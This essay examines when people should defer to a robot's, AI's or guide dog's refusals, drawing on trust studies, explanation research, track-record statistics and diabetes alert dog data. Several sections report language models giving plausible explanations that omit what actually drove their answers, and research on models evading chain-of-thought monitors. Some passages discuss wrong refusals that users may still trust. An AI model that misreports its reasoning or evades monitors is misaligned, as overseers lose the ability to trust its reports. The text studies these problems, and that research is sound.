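Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the idea with a small humanoid robot standing near an edge. A person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no surface in front of it, so it refused and said there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, the robot answered only that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot walked forward.

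The robot's first reason was much more useful than its second because the person could check it by looking at the edge. The exchange also let the person add a fact the robot lacked, which was that they would catch it. Walking off an edge is dangerous for a robot on its own but may be safe if someone is about to catch it. But the robot had no evidence that the person would keep this promise, and a careless or hostile person could have made the same one. An agent that explains its refusals also shows people what they would have to say to get around them.

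*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond, which the demonstration did not. In the study, 38 people played a firefighting game alongside a robot, and some fires needed both the player and the robot. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was rescuing someone elsewhere in the building, out of the player's sight. Half of the players saw the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

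The players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 during the game.

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| A reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

With the explanation, trust still fell at first but then recovered almost completely. The players may have reacted first to being left alone with a fire and only later considered whether the robot had a good excuse. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, the explanation made little difference. Overall trust fell by 6.4 points without it and by 5.8 points with it.

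Webb and colleagues measured acceptability. The players had no way to check the robot's story, so an invented rescue would presumably have restored their trust just as well. The recovery was deserved in this game because the robot really was helping someone, but it would have been overtrust if the robot had been making excuses.

### The wording of a refusal

*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) examines how blunt a robot should be. In the study, 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. The robot responded with either a mild question, such as whether the student should be asking for that, or a rebuke that called the request wrong.

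Viewers thought the rebuke was too harsh a response to the request for a hint, and they liked the robot less after it. Jackson and colleagues also found some evidence that merely questioning the request to search the wallet was too mild, but this did not make the robot less likeable. They conclude that a robot unsure which tone to use should err on the side of mildness.

The wording had no measurable effect on how wrong viewers thought each request was, or on whether they thought the robot should obey it. A robot could therefore soften a refusal without weakening people's sense that the request was improper. But the rebuke also didn't make viewers think any worse of a request.

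Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, had 31 people speak to a robot themselves. Each person played a worker whose teammate had left the room, and made four kinds of request to the robot, ranging from a harmless prank to handing over the teammate's payment code. The robot refused bluntly, made a familiar and slightly sarcastic remark, apologised formally while citing its duty, or expressed vague surprise. Participants rated the responses out of seven.

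| Style of response | How effective it would be | How appropriate it was |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Formal and apologetic | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Familiar and indirect | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Vague | 3.65 | 4.62 |

Here "effective" means that participants expected the response to deal with the improper request. Mott and colleagues did not observe whether anyone gave up the request. Their results favour clear refusals, which also have a practical advantage, because a principal who hears the robot express only surprise may not realise that it has refused, and so may not look for the reason.

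Studies of language models have found similar results. In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared ways for a model to deny a request. People found brief denials without a reason more frustrating and less useful than the alternatives, and generally liked responses that redirected them to something the model could do. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge responses to sensitive questions. Giving general information without dangerous details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's reasons for asking made almost no difference to their ratings.

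These ratings again measure acceptability. They can't show whether a refusal was right if people with harmless and harmful purposes rate it the same. The user often knows more than the model about whether it was right, because the user knows what the information is for. A reason for the refusal can therefore be useful even if the user can't check it. If a model declines to discuss a drug dose because the amount could harm a person, a vet can explain that the patient is a horse. However, a poisoner could make the same claim, just as anyone could have promised to catch the robot.

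### Simulated trust in the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) introduce the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark in *When Robots Say No* (not the similarly titled paper by Webb and colleagues). It is a simulation for training and comparing software agents that receive commands of uncertain risk. An agent can obey, refuse with or without an explanation, ask for clarification or propose something safer. The benchmark scores it on safety, the accuracy of its refusals and "trust".

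While an agent is being scored, trust is a number between 0 and 1 that a formula, not a person, updates after each action. It rises after a safe outcome and falls after a harmful one. It also rises when the agent explains a refusal, by the same amount whether the refusal was right or wrong, so an agent can gain trust by explaining a mistaken refusal.

Kuzmenko and Shvai based parts of the formula on ratings from 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine. Each read ten short stories about plainly risky commands, such as an order to carry an overloaded crate. In each story the robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern, or refused and offered a safer alternative. Average trust was 2.84 out of seven when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with concern, and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

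These ratings show that people prefer a considerate refusal to obedience when a command is dangerous. They cannot show that explaining a refusal increases trust, because nobody rated a refusal without an explanation. All the commands were unsafe, so the ratings also don't cover cases where the agent was wrong to refuse.

In the benchmark's results, trust scores differed widely from precision, the share of refusals that were justified. An agent that refused whenever its risk estimate passed a fixed level scored 0.26 for trust, although 91 per cent of its refusals were justified. An agent trained on the benchmark scored 0.98, with 78 per cent of its refusals justified. The trained agent deserved some of that trust, because it let far fewer risky commands end in harm (0.5 per cent, against 26 per cent). But Kuzmenko and Shvai estimate that a balanced level of trust is about 0.70, so by their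 standard 0.98 is overtrust.

The simulation offers better evidence about asking questions. In the benchmark, a request for clarification halves the noise in the agent's estimate of risk. When the researchers removed the options to clarify and to propose alternatives, harm from risky commands rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent, and the agent's refusals became much less accurate. The size of that effect depends on the rules of the simulation, but the mechanism is plausible. Asking a question can give the agent information that prevents a wrong override, while an explanation comes after the agent has already decided.

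### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Experiments on AI advice come closer to measuring calibration, because researchers routinely make some of the advice wrong. Advice, like a warning, is not an override, but the person must similarly decide whether to defer to a system that disagrees with them.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

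Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern when 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI's help. Explanations raised people's acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Their rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Accepting more advice made people's decisions more accurate overall, but only because the AI was right three times out of four. The same change would not help a principal whose agent's overrides are mostly wrong.

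Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the AI more. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its assessments agreed, so the agreement was no evidence that it was right. Seeing the assessments conflict did not change people's decisions. Outside the experiment, agreement can be good evidence if the two sources are independent, just as matching airspeed displays are good evidence only if they use different sensors.

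Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had no good way to check the AI. They showed each of 125 high school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Depending on their group, they saw the answer alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. The last column of the table divides the first figure by the second.

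| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people who saw it told the two apart about as well as people who saw the arguments for and against. Even the summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The argument that the answer was right increased acceptance of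 wrong answers, but only by four points. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

Two kinds of explanation worked best. People who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers, while those who read the full reasoning accepted more right ones. The full reasoning is preferable when insisting against a correct agent is much worse than yielding to a mistaken one, as it is at a kerb.

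Neither explanation helped much. A ratio of 1.4 means that people were only 1.4 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The imaginary guide dog in the earlier example was 19 times as likely to refuse an unsafe command as a safe one. If the agent's override is already strong evidence, an explanation that the principal cannot check adds little.

Participants were also poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful for understanding its answer, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and were right 56 per cent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and were right 67 per cent of the time. A principal who finds an explanation helpful may therefore have been persuaded by it without judging the answer any better.

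### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can reduce overtrust if it makes the agent's claim easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 people, most of whom worked on mazes with a simulated AI. To check the AI's suggested exit in a hard maze, people normally had to solve the maze themselves. When the AI drew its route, they could see whether the line passed through a wall. In hard mazes, this made them less likely to accept wrong answers. Explanations that took as much effort to check as solving the maze did not help in the same way.

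The results of Bansal and colleagues and of Vasconcelos and colleagues can therefore both be right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites them as conflicting, but the two studies tested different kinds of explanation. A highlighted phrase in a review gives a reader a reason to agree with the AI without settling whether the whole review is positive, whereas a line through a wall proves that the route is wrong.

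The difference follows from the earlier arithmetic for checking an override, because a check that loses fewer points is worth making in more cases. When the dog stopped for a possible branch, feeling for it meant losing 2 points and was the best choice if the chance that the dog was right was between 1 and 80 per cent. If a guide robot could announce that the branch was at head height on the right, feeling for it might mean losing only half a point, and checking would then be best between 0.25 and 95 per cent.

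People also need a reason to make the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a larger reward for being right reduced overreliance. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which reviews this research, adds that measures to make people think harder can reduce overreliance even though people like them less. Koo and colleagues found the same split between liking and performance among drivers, so a developer who chooses the explanation users prefer may choose one that helps them less.

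With language models, a link to a source often serves the same purpose as the line through the maze. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how people used a model's answers with and without explanations and sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. That differs from Mishra and colleagues' result, perhaps because a text that contradicts itself must contain an error, whereas two estimates of a car's price may differ for reasons other than error.

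Easy checks help less when the principal already knows the answer. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they knew a solution immediately judged the AI correctly 80 per cent of the time with no explanation and 62 per cent with arguments for and against. These groups were probably small, since the researchers chose problems that most participants could not solve. Still, the result is a reason not to make a pilot who can see the ground clearly listen to arguments about it.

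### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A reason can be true without being what caused the override. Suppose a guide robot refuses to cross because a reflection confused its camera, then reports a car that happens to be coming. The handler is right to wait, because the car is real. But if they conclude that the robot is good at detecting cars, they will trust it too much the next time there is a reflection. A true reason can justify deferring this time, but it helps the handler predict whether later overrides will be right only if it also caused this one.

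Briggs and Scheutz's robot looks up the stored fact that blocked a command and turns it into a sentence, so the reason it gives is closely tied to the cause of its refusal. Language models generate explanations the way they generate any other text, and nothing guarantees that an explanation describes how they reached their answer.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models began choosing "A" on new questions even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of 13 tasks. In their explanations, the models argued plausibly for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

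Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering are more open, but not reliably so. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for later ones may differ.

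Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks (*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, 2025). This is only partly reassuring about refusals, because a model can often decide to refuse without long calculation, and the reason it then gives may be a rationalization.

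Most users do not see the full reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries, which adds another step at which the account can change. Users also cannot easily recognise a genuine account. In the same study, participants judged whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the model's own reasoning helpful in 57 per cent of cases, and arguments written afterwards by a different model helpful in 83 per cent, although those arguments could not have contributed to the answer.

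A principal can test a stated reason by changing the thing it refers to. If a robot refuses to walk because there is no support ahead, someone can turn it to face the middle of the table. If it still refuses, the lack of support was not the whole reason. Cancro and colleagues describe a kind of explanation that makes this test easier, in which the agent states how much its input would have to change to alter its decision. A medical program that blocks a prescription could state the largest dose it would allow. The doctor could compare that limit with a reference book, then enter a lower dose to see whether the program allows it.

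### "Unsafe" and "car approaching from the left"

Suppose a guide robot refuses to leave the kerb, and each of its refusals has a 16 per cent chance of being justified, like those of the dog in the earlier example. If the robot says "unsafe" every time it refuses, hearing the word doesn't change that probability, because the robot says it whether or not the refusal is justified.

If the robot announces "car approaching from the left", the handler still starts at 16 per cent, but now knows where to check.

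| | "Unsafe" | "Car approaching from the left" |
|---|---|---|
| What the principal can check | Traffic, the ground, obstacles and anything else that might be dangerous | Traffic from the left |
| What would contradict it | Nothing in particular | An empty road to the left |
| When the refusal should end | Unclear | When the car has passed or stopped |
| How it can mislead | It sounds the same even if the robot has detected nothing | The principal may look only to the left |

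Suppose a blind handler who listens carefully to the left hears a car in 90 per cent of cases when the refusal is justified and in 5 per cent when it isn't (again, the numbers are invented). Hearing a car raises the chance that the robot is right from 16 to 78 per cent, while hearing nothing lowers it to 2 per cent. Silence is new evidence only if the handler listens longer or more closely than before giving the command.

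The handler should stay on the kerb even at 2 per cent, which is far above the earlier threshold of about 0.01 per cent for yielding at a road crossing. The specific reason is still useful because it applies only for a short time, whereas "unsafe" could remain true indefinitely. The handler can wait for the car to pass and repeat the command, or ask a passer-by whether anything is coming from the left. If the robot keeps reporting an approaching car for several minutes on a silent street, the handler has good reason to suspect its sensors.

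A sighted person whose powered wheelchair refuses to cross can check much better by looking. But the wheelchair may be right about the danger and wrong about its direction. If it gives the wrong side in one of every ten justified refusals, there is still a 1.9 per cent chance that the refusal is justified after the person has had a perfect view of an empty road to the left, so they have to look to the right as well before insisting.

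## Keeping and reading a track record

Most of the examples so far assume that the principal knows how often an agent's overrides are justified. In practice, the principal has to estimate this from past overrides. There may be few of them, and many were impossible to check.

### What to write down

Memory is a poor guide to an agent's reliability, so the principal needs a written log that covers five things for each override.

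| What to log | Example from a guide dog handler's log |
|---|---|
| The instruction | "Forward", after listening for about ten seconds |
| The conditions | Main road, heavy rain, a lorry had just gone by |
| The response | Waited, asked a passer-by, then repeated the command |
| What the handler later learned | A cyclist without lights had been turning across the team's path |
| Who judged it | The passer-by, who described the cyclist before hearing about the dog |

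A handler who is fond of a dog may judge its refusals generously, and a passer-by may agree out of politeness, so the log should include the source of each verdict. It should also allow "unknown" as a verdict, because if the handler guesses instead, the log will mostly reflect what the handler already thought of the dog.

The order of events matters too. Diabetes alert dogs warn their owners when blood sugar leaves its safe range, but *How effective are trained dogs at alerting their owners to changes* (Rooney, Guest and colleagues, 2019) describes dogs that sometimes alert only after the owner has done a blood test. The dog may be responding to the owner's behaviour, so the researchers left these alerts out. Someone reading a log without times would have credited the dog with them.

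Missed overrides are harder to log because nothing happens at the time to prompt an entry. A guide dog handler can note bumps, near misses and warnings from other people, and roughly how many commands the dog obeyed. Owners of diabetes alert dogs can look for misses by testing their blood at routine times, whatever the dog does. Rooney and colleagues discarded any day with fewer than six readings. They also found that the logs didn't reliably show when a dog was away from its owner, for instance while a child was at school, so some recorded misses may have happened when the dog wasn't there.

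Other people may also need the log. The crew who landed the faulty Lion Air aircraft left important details out of their log, so the next crew had to work out the problem from the beginning.

### What a small record can show

Suppose that a principal has checked 20 overrides and found 18 of them justified. That is 90 per cent, but a short run of good results is partly luck. If the principal began with no idea of the agent's precision and considered every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely (a uniform prior), the estimate is:

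(18 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 86 per cent

The formula adds one imaginary justified override and one imaginary wrong one to the record. There is a 95 per cent probability that the true precision is between about 70 and 97 per cent.

The correction matters most when the record is very short. Among the 27 diabetes alert dogs that Rooney and colleagues studied, one caught the only episode of low blood sugar in its record, and another caught all 28 in its record. Both scored 100 per cent, but the same formula gives the first dog 67 per cent and the second 97 per cent.

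A perfect record can also hide a fairly high error rate. If one in ten of an agent's overrides is wrong, there is still a 4 per cent chance that 30 in a row will be justified. At one override a month, collecting those 30 takes two and a half years. An airline pilot who gets a collision avoidance advisory every eight years would need 240 years. Diabetes alert dogs provide evidence much faster. Eight dogs in one study averaged 16 to 20 alerts a week, according to MPR News' *Can dogs help sniff out low blood sugar in diabetes?* (2016).

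An imprecise estimate may be good enough. In the earlier example of a halt mid-crossing, the handler needed to be 60 per cent sure the dog was right before yielding. A range of 70 to 97 per cent is entirely above that, so the handler should yield and does not need a longer record for this decision.

Principals usually start with some information. If similar agents have a precision of about 80 per cent, the principal could replace the two imaginary overrides in the formula with ten, eight of them justified. Two wrong overrides at the start would then lower the estimate from 80 to 67 per cent. With a uniform prior, they would lower it from 50 to 25 per cent, which is too large a drop for two events.

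Cancro and colleagues distinguish an agent's overall success rate from its success rate in cases like the present one. The second is more relevant but rests on fewer cases. Suppose the dog made 12 of its 20 overrides at kerbs, all of them justified, and eight on the pavement, six of them justified. The estimated success rates are 93 per cent at kerbs and 70 per cent on the pavement, but their ranges (75 to almost 100 per cent, and 40 to 93 per cent) overlap so much that the dog may be equally good at both.

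All these ranges assume that each override is separate evidence. If the same loose drain cover caused ten of the 20, the record contains closer to 11 pieces of evidence than 20.

### Overrides that nobody could check

Suppose an agent has made 20 overrides, and the principal could check only eight, of which seven were justified. Without further assumptions, this record shows only that the agent's precision, the share of its 20 overrides that were justified, was between 35 and 95 per cent. It was 35 per cent if all 12 unchecked overrides were wrong (7 of 20 justified) and 95 per cent if they were all justified (19 of 20). Estimating precision at about seven in eight requires assuming that the unchecked overrides were justified about as often as the checked ones.

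The overrides a principal can check may differ from the rest. A guide dog might be excellent at stopping for barriers, which its handler can touch, but often refuse to cross an empty road. The log would then list the stops at barriers as justified and the refusals at roads as unknown.

Every override that someone checks narrows the range, whether the override was right or wrong. In this invented continuation, the handler's dog wears a small camera.

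| Evidence | Justified | Wrong | Unknown | Precision is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The handler's own checks | 7 | 1 | 12 | 35% and 95% |
| Camera footage settles five more | 11 | 2 | 7 | 55% and 90% |
| Witnesses settle three more | 13 | 3 | 4 | 65% and 85% |

Later evidence must be able to show that the override was wrong. A handler who keeps asking passers-by until one remembers a car will move overrides from "unknown" to "justified" but never to "wrong". The principal should also decide beforehand how long to wait for a danger to appear. Some owners of diabetes alert dogs believe, perhaps correctly, that their dogs can detect a change before blood sugar leaves the safe range. But blood sugar rises and falls all day, so almost any alert will look right to an owner who waits long enough.

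An independent sensor can settle cases that the principal cannot. A second observer helps most when they judge the situation without knowing what the agent did. Even careful observers disagree. For *An Owner-Independent Investigation of Diabetes Alert Dog Performance*, Wilson, Morant and colleagues (2019) had two people mark the alerts in the same footage of two dogs. Their agreement was 0.85 for one dog and 0.70 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

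Checking a random sample avoids the bias towards easy cases. If the principal had picked the eight overrides at random and found seven justified, the estimate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 52 to 97. If an agent had made 200 overrides, checking the 100 easiest would leave a gap of 50 points between the lowest and highest possible shares of justified overrides, because the other 100 could all be justified or all unjustified. Checking 20 at random and finding 18 justified would give a 95 per cent range of 70 to 97 per cent, with a fifth as many checks.

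The principal has to arrange a random sample in advance, because the evidence about a passing car soon disappears. A handler could record every walk and ask a sighted friend to review a random selection of the refusals. A handler without a camera could ask the friend to come along on randomly chosen days. The friend would then also see missed overrides, which the handler's own log is likely to leave out.

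### Insisting as an experiment

Insisting on going ahead is the most direct way to learn what would have happened, but it would be reckless at a road crossing. If 16 per cent of a dog's refusals are justified, about one such experiment in six would endanger the handler and dog, along with any driver who swerved to avoid them. Neither the dog nor the driver would have agreed to take part.

Insisting as a test is acceptable when the worst result is minor, the principal can undo it, and it falls only on people who have accepted the risk. The principal can sometimes create these conditions. In the example of the low branch, walking into it lost the handler 200 points and a needless detour lost 10, which made the yielding threshold 4.8 per cent. A handler who puts on a padded hat and walks slowly might lose only 20 points by hitting the branch, which raises the threshold to 33 per cent. If the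 dog is right 16 per cent of the time, insisting is then the better choice even without counting the value of what the handler learns.

Software makes safe experiments easier. If a program refuses to run a command because the command would delete important files, the user can run it on a copy of the files and see what disappears. A simulator can serve the same purpose for an aircraft. Where no safe version exists, the principal will not learn whether some overrides were right.

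### Diabetes alert dogs

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin to control their blood sugar (glucose). A severe low can be fatal, and frequent highs damage the body over the years. A diabetes alert dog responds to a change in glucose by pawing, licking or staring at its owner, or by fetching the testing kit. The dog doesn't override its owner, because it doesn't block or refuse anything, but the owner still has to decide whether to heed the alert. A glucose reading soon shows whether the dog was right, so it is unusually easy to compare the dog's record with the owner's opinion of the dog.

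In a study published in 2017, Evan Los and colleagues followed eight dogs and their owners for a week each. The owners wore glucose sensors whose readings they could not see. Healio's conference report, *Service dogs can detect hypoglycemia, alert companion* (2016), says that the dogs gave a timely alert in 36 per cent of 45 episodes of low blood sugar. When dog and sensor both detected a low, the sensor would have warned the owner a median of 22 minutes earlier. Only 12 per cent of the dogs' alerts came during a low.

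Another 2017 study, led by the psychologist Linda Gonder-Frederick, covered 14 dogs. Three of them did better than chance, according to WNYC's *The Hope And Hype Of Diabetic Alert Dogs*. Souza, Silva and colleagues (2026) report in *What Is the Role of Diabetic Alert Dogs in Glycemic Monitoring* that these dogs caught 35.9 per cent of blood-sugar lows while their owners were awake and 22.2 per cent while they slept.

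Rooney and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion using owners' logs of about 4,000 episodes of high or low glucose, covering 27 dogs trained by the British charity Medical Detection Dogs. Wilson and colleagues then studied eight dogs from the same charity without relying on owners to record the alerts. They put cameras in homes and a workplace for 5 to 14 days, gave the owners glucose sensors with covered screens, and had people who couldn't see the glucose readings mark the alerts on silent video.

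| Study | Dogs | Who recorded the alerts | How the study found lows | Lows caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los and colleagues | 8 | Owners | Hidden sensor | 36% | 12% (lows only) |
| Gonder-Frederick and colleagues | 14 | Owners | Sensor | 35.9% awake, 22.2% asleep | – |
| Rooney and colleagues | 27 | Owners | Owners' own readings | 83% (median) | 81% (median, highs and lows) |
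| Wilson and colleagues | 8 | Researchers, from video | Hidden sensor | 55.9% | 69.7% (highs and lows) |

Little has appeared since. Souza and colleagues reviewed ten studies of alert dogs, and the latest publication date they give is 2019.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that some studies had more thorough checks for missed lows than others. An owner who feels well and gets no alert has little reason to test, so a mild low that the dog misses may never enter the log. Rooney and colleagues' figures for each dog suggest that this mattered. The three owners who did the fewest routine tests, between 0.3 and 2.2 a day, had the only three dogs that caught every recorded high and low. For the owner at 0.3 a day, almost every reading followed an alert, so there was little chance of recording a miss. Some dogs whose owners tested often also did very well, including one that caught 90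 of 92 lows, so infrequent testing doesn't explain all the high scores.

The studies also defined a correct alert differently. Los and colleagues counted alerts as correct only during lows, and used one limit, 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), for everyone. Wilson and colleagues point out that seven of the eight dogs in that study were also trained to detect highs. Medical Detection Dogs trains each dog to its owner's own limits. One owner's dog in the video study was trained to alert below 6.0 mmol/L, so an alert at 5 mmol/L would be correct for that owner but not by Los's definition.

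A dog's score can change with the choice of limits, even when the dog behaves the same way. When Wilson and colleagues counted only extreme highs and lows, the share of correct alerts fell from 69.7 to 50.4 per cent. When they allowed a margin of 0.5 mmol/L around each owner's limits, it rose to 75.3 per cent.

The dogs in the two hidden-sensor studies by Los and Wilson may have been about equally good at telling low from normal glucose. Los's dogs alerted 3.2 times as often during lows as when glucose was normal, and Wilson's 2.8 times as often. Suppose a dog alerts three times as often when something is wrong. If something is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 14 per cent of its alerts will be right. If something is wrong 40 per cent of the time, because the definition includes highs and uses narrow limits, 67 per cent will be right. These hypothetical results are close to the 12 and 69.7 per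 cent that the studies found.

Confusion about what a rate refers to can hide a poor record. Souza and colleagues say that no study reported a false alarm rate above 20 per cent, and that the rate for the dogs in Los's study was about 2 per cent a day. Yet 88 per cent of those dogs' alerts came when the owner's glucose was not low. At 16 to 20 alerts a week, that is 2.0 to 2.5 such alerts a day, so the review may have misreported a daily count as a percentage. A principal told that an agent has a 2 per cent false alarm rate should ask whether that means 2 per cent of its alarms, of safe situations or of days.

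Differences between the dogs probably also contributed. The dogs in Los's study came from several training programmes, whereas Medical Detection Dogs accredits a dog only if it has caught at least 75 per cent of lows for three months, with fewer than 15 per cent of its alerts false. But the charity had an interest in the results. Several people who worked on the video study were its employees, and one was its co-founder, although the statistician who did most of the analysis had no financial stake. Nine of the 14 owners approached agreed to take part, and owners who doubted their dogs may have been less willing.

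### What owners believe about their dogs

In Los's study, owners rated their confidence in their dogs' ability to detect lows at 7.9 out of ten, although the dogs caught about one low in three. Los told Healio that this gap could lead people to rely too much on a poor diagnostic tool. The two numbers are on different scales, though, and an owner might have good reason to be confident, for example if the dog catches the worst lows. The belief held by owners in Gonder-Frederick's study is easier to test. Before the study began, they thought their dogs would be more accurate than their glucose devices, but the dogs were not.

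Owners' stories favour the dogs partly because of who keeps good records. All 17 owners in *Investigation into the Value of Trained Glycaemia Alert Dogs to Clients* (Rooney, Morant and Guest, 2013) reported benefits such as fewer calls to paramedics. Only ten supplied adequate records of their dogs' alerts, and eight of those ten dogs alerted consistently more often when glucose was out of range. The benefits may be real even if the dog is unreliable, because an owner who tests after every alert will test more often and find some lows by chance.

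Even if owners overestimate their dogs, their confidence may still reflect which dogs are better. In both 2019 studies, dogs tended to perform better if their instructor rated the owner as more confident in them. But the instructors may have known the dogs' records when they gave the ratings, and confidence might also improve a dog's performance, because a confident owner responds to its alerts and rewards the correct ones.

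The video showed how much owners differ in their responses to alerts. Two of the eight tested their blood after every alert. Another ignored 38 per cent of 73 alerts, and a fourth rewarded the dog without testing after 20 per cent of its alerts. Dogs whose owners ignored more alerts tended to miss more episodes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that ignored dogs learn to stop alerting and that dogs rewarded without a test learn that any alert earns a reward. But the study had only eight pairs, and the causation could also run the other way, since owners have good reason to ignore an unreliable dog.

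### False alarms, misses and trust

The same number of mistakes can affect people differently depending on the type of mistake. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. Some worked alone, and the others had an automated aid that called out when it detected a fault. Over 80 trials, half with a fault, one version of the aid was always right, another gave 32 false alarms but missed no faults, and a third missed 32 faults but gave no false alarms.

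The misses seemed to affect only what students did during silence, which fits the theory that misses make people watch the gauge when no alarm sounds. False alarms should in theory only make people slower to act on an alarm, but they also affected behaviour during silence. Even when no alarm had sounded, students whose aid gave false alarms tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid. This suggests that they were looking at the gauge, although they had no need to because this aid's silence was always right. They were also worse at detecting faults than students who had no aid.

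A principal can avoid this mistake by keeping separate records of the agent's overrides and of the commands it obeyed. A guide dog that often refuses for no reason may still be very reliable when it obeys. The experiment used extreme error rates and only about eight students per group, so it is better evidence that false alarms can reduce people's trust in the absence of an alarm than of how often this happens.

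False alarms may eventually make people ignore true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looks for this effect in 495 real alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 45 per cent were false, and the share varied from 28 to 58 per cent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), describes the same pattern across five facilities.

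Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic on radar, so they did not have to rely only on the alerts' track record. A blind handler at a kerb has much less information, so this result gives little reassurance that handlers will keep heeding a dog that often refuses wrongly. Even where false alerts were most common, about four in ten alerts were true. By contrast, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false. A controller there could ignore every alert for months and almost always be right.

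An alert can also be correct but unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated from the length of alerts and the controllers' responses that 62 per cent of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were unnecessary. Some of those may have been correct warnings about aircraft that a controller was already moving apart. A log of overrides should separately record cases where the agent correctly stopped something its principal was already about to stop, because the agent judged those cases well but intervened when it didn't need to.

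People can learn an agent's error rates if they get feedback. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combines earlier experiments and finds that people more often acted on alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were right, and checked more when the aid performed worse. In Schuler's own experiments, participants adjusted from one trial to the next, and those who were told the likelihood that an alarm was right adjusted slightly faster. Unlike Dixon and colleagues' students, they adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately. Both groups learned the right answer after each trial. When a principal can't see the outcome, experience cannot correct their opinion of the agent, and a log with independent checks has to replace the feedback.

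### Trust after a mistake

A single wrong override should reduce trust less when the agent has a longer record. If an agent with 18 justified overrides out of 20 makes another wrong one, the estimate of its precision falls from 86 to 83 per cent. The agent then needs seven more justified overrides to restore the estimate, which takes seven months at one a month. For an agent with no record, one mistake lowers the estimate from 50 to 33 per cent. The sharp loss of trust in the virtual maze, where people had seen the robot guide them only once, was therefore more reasonable than it may look.

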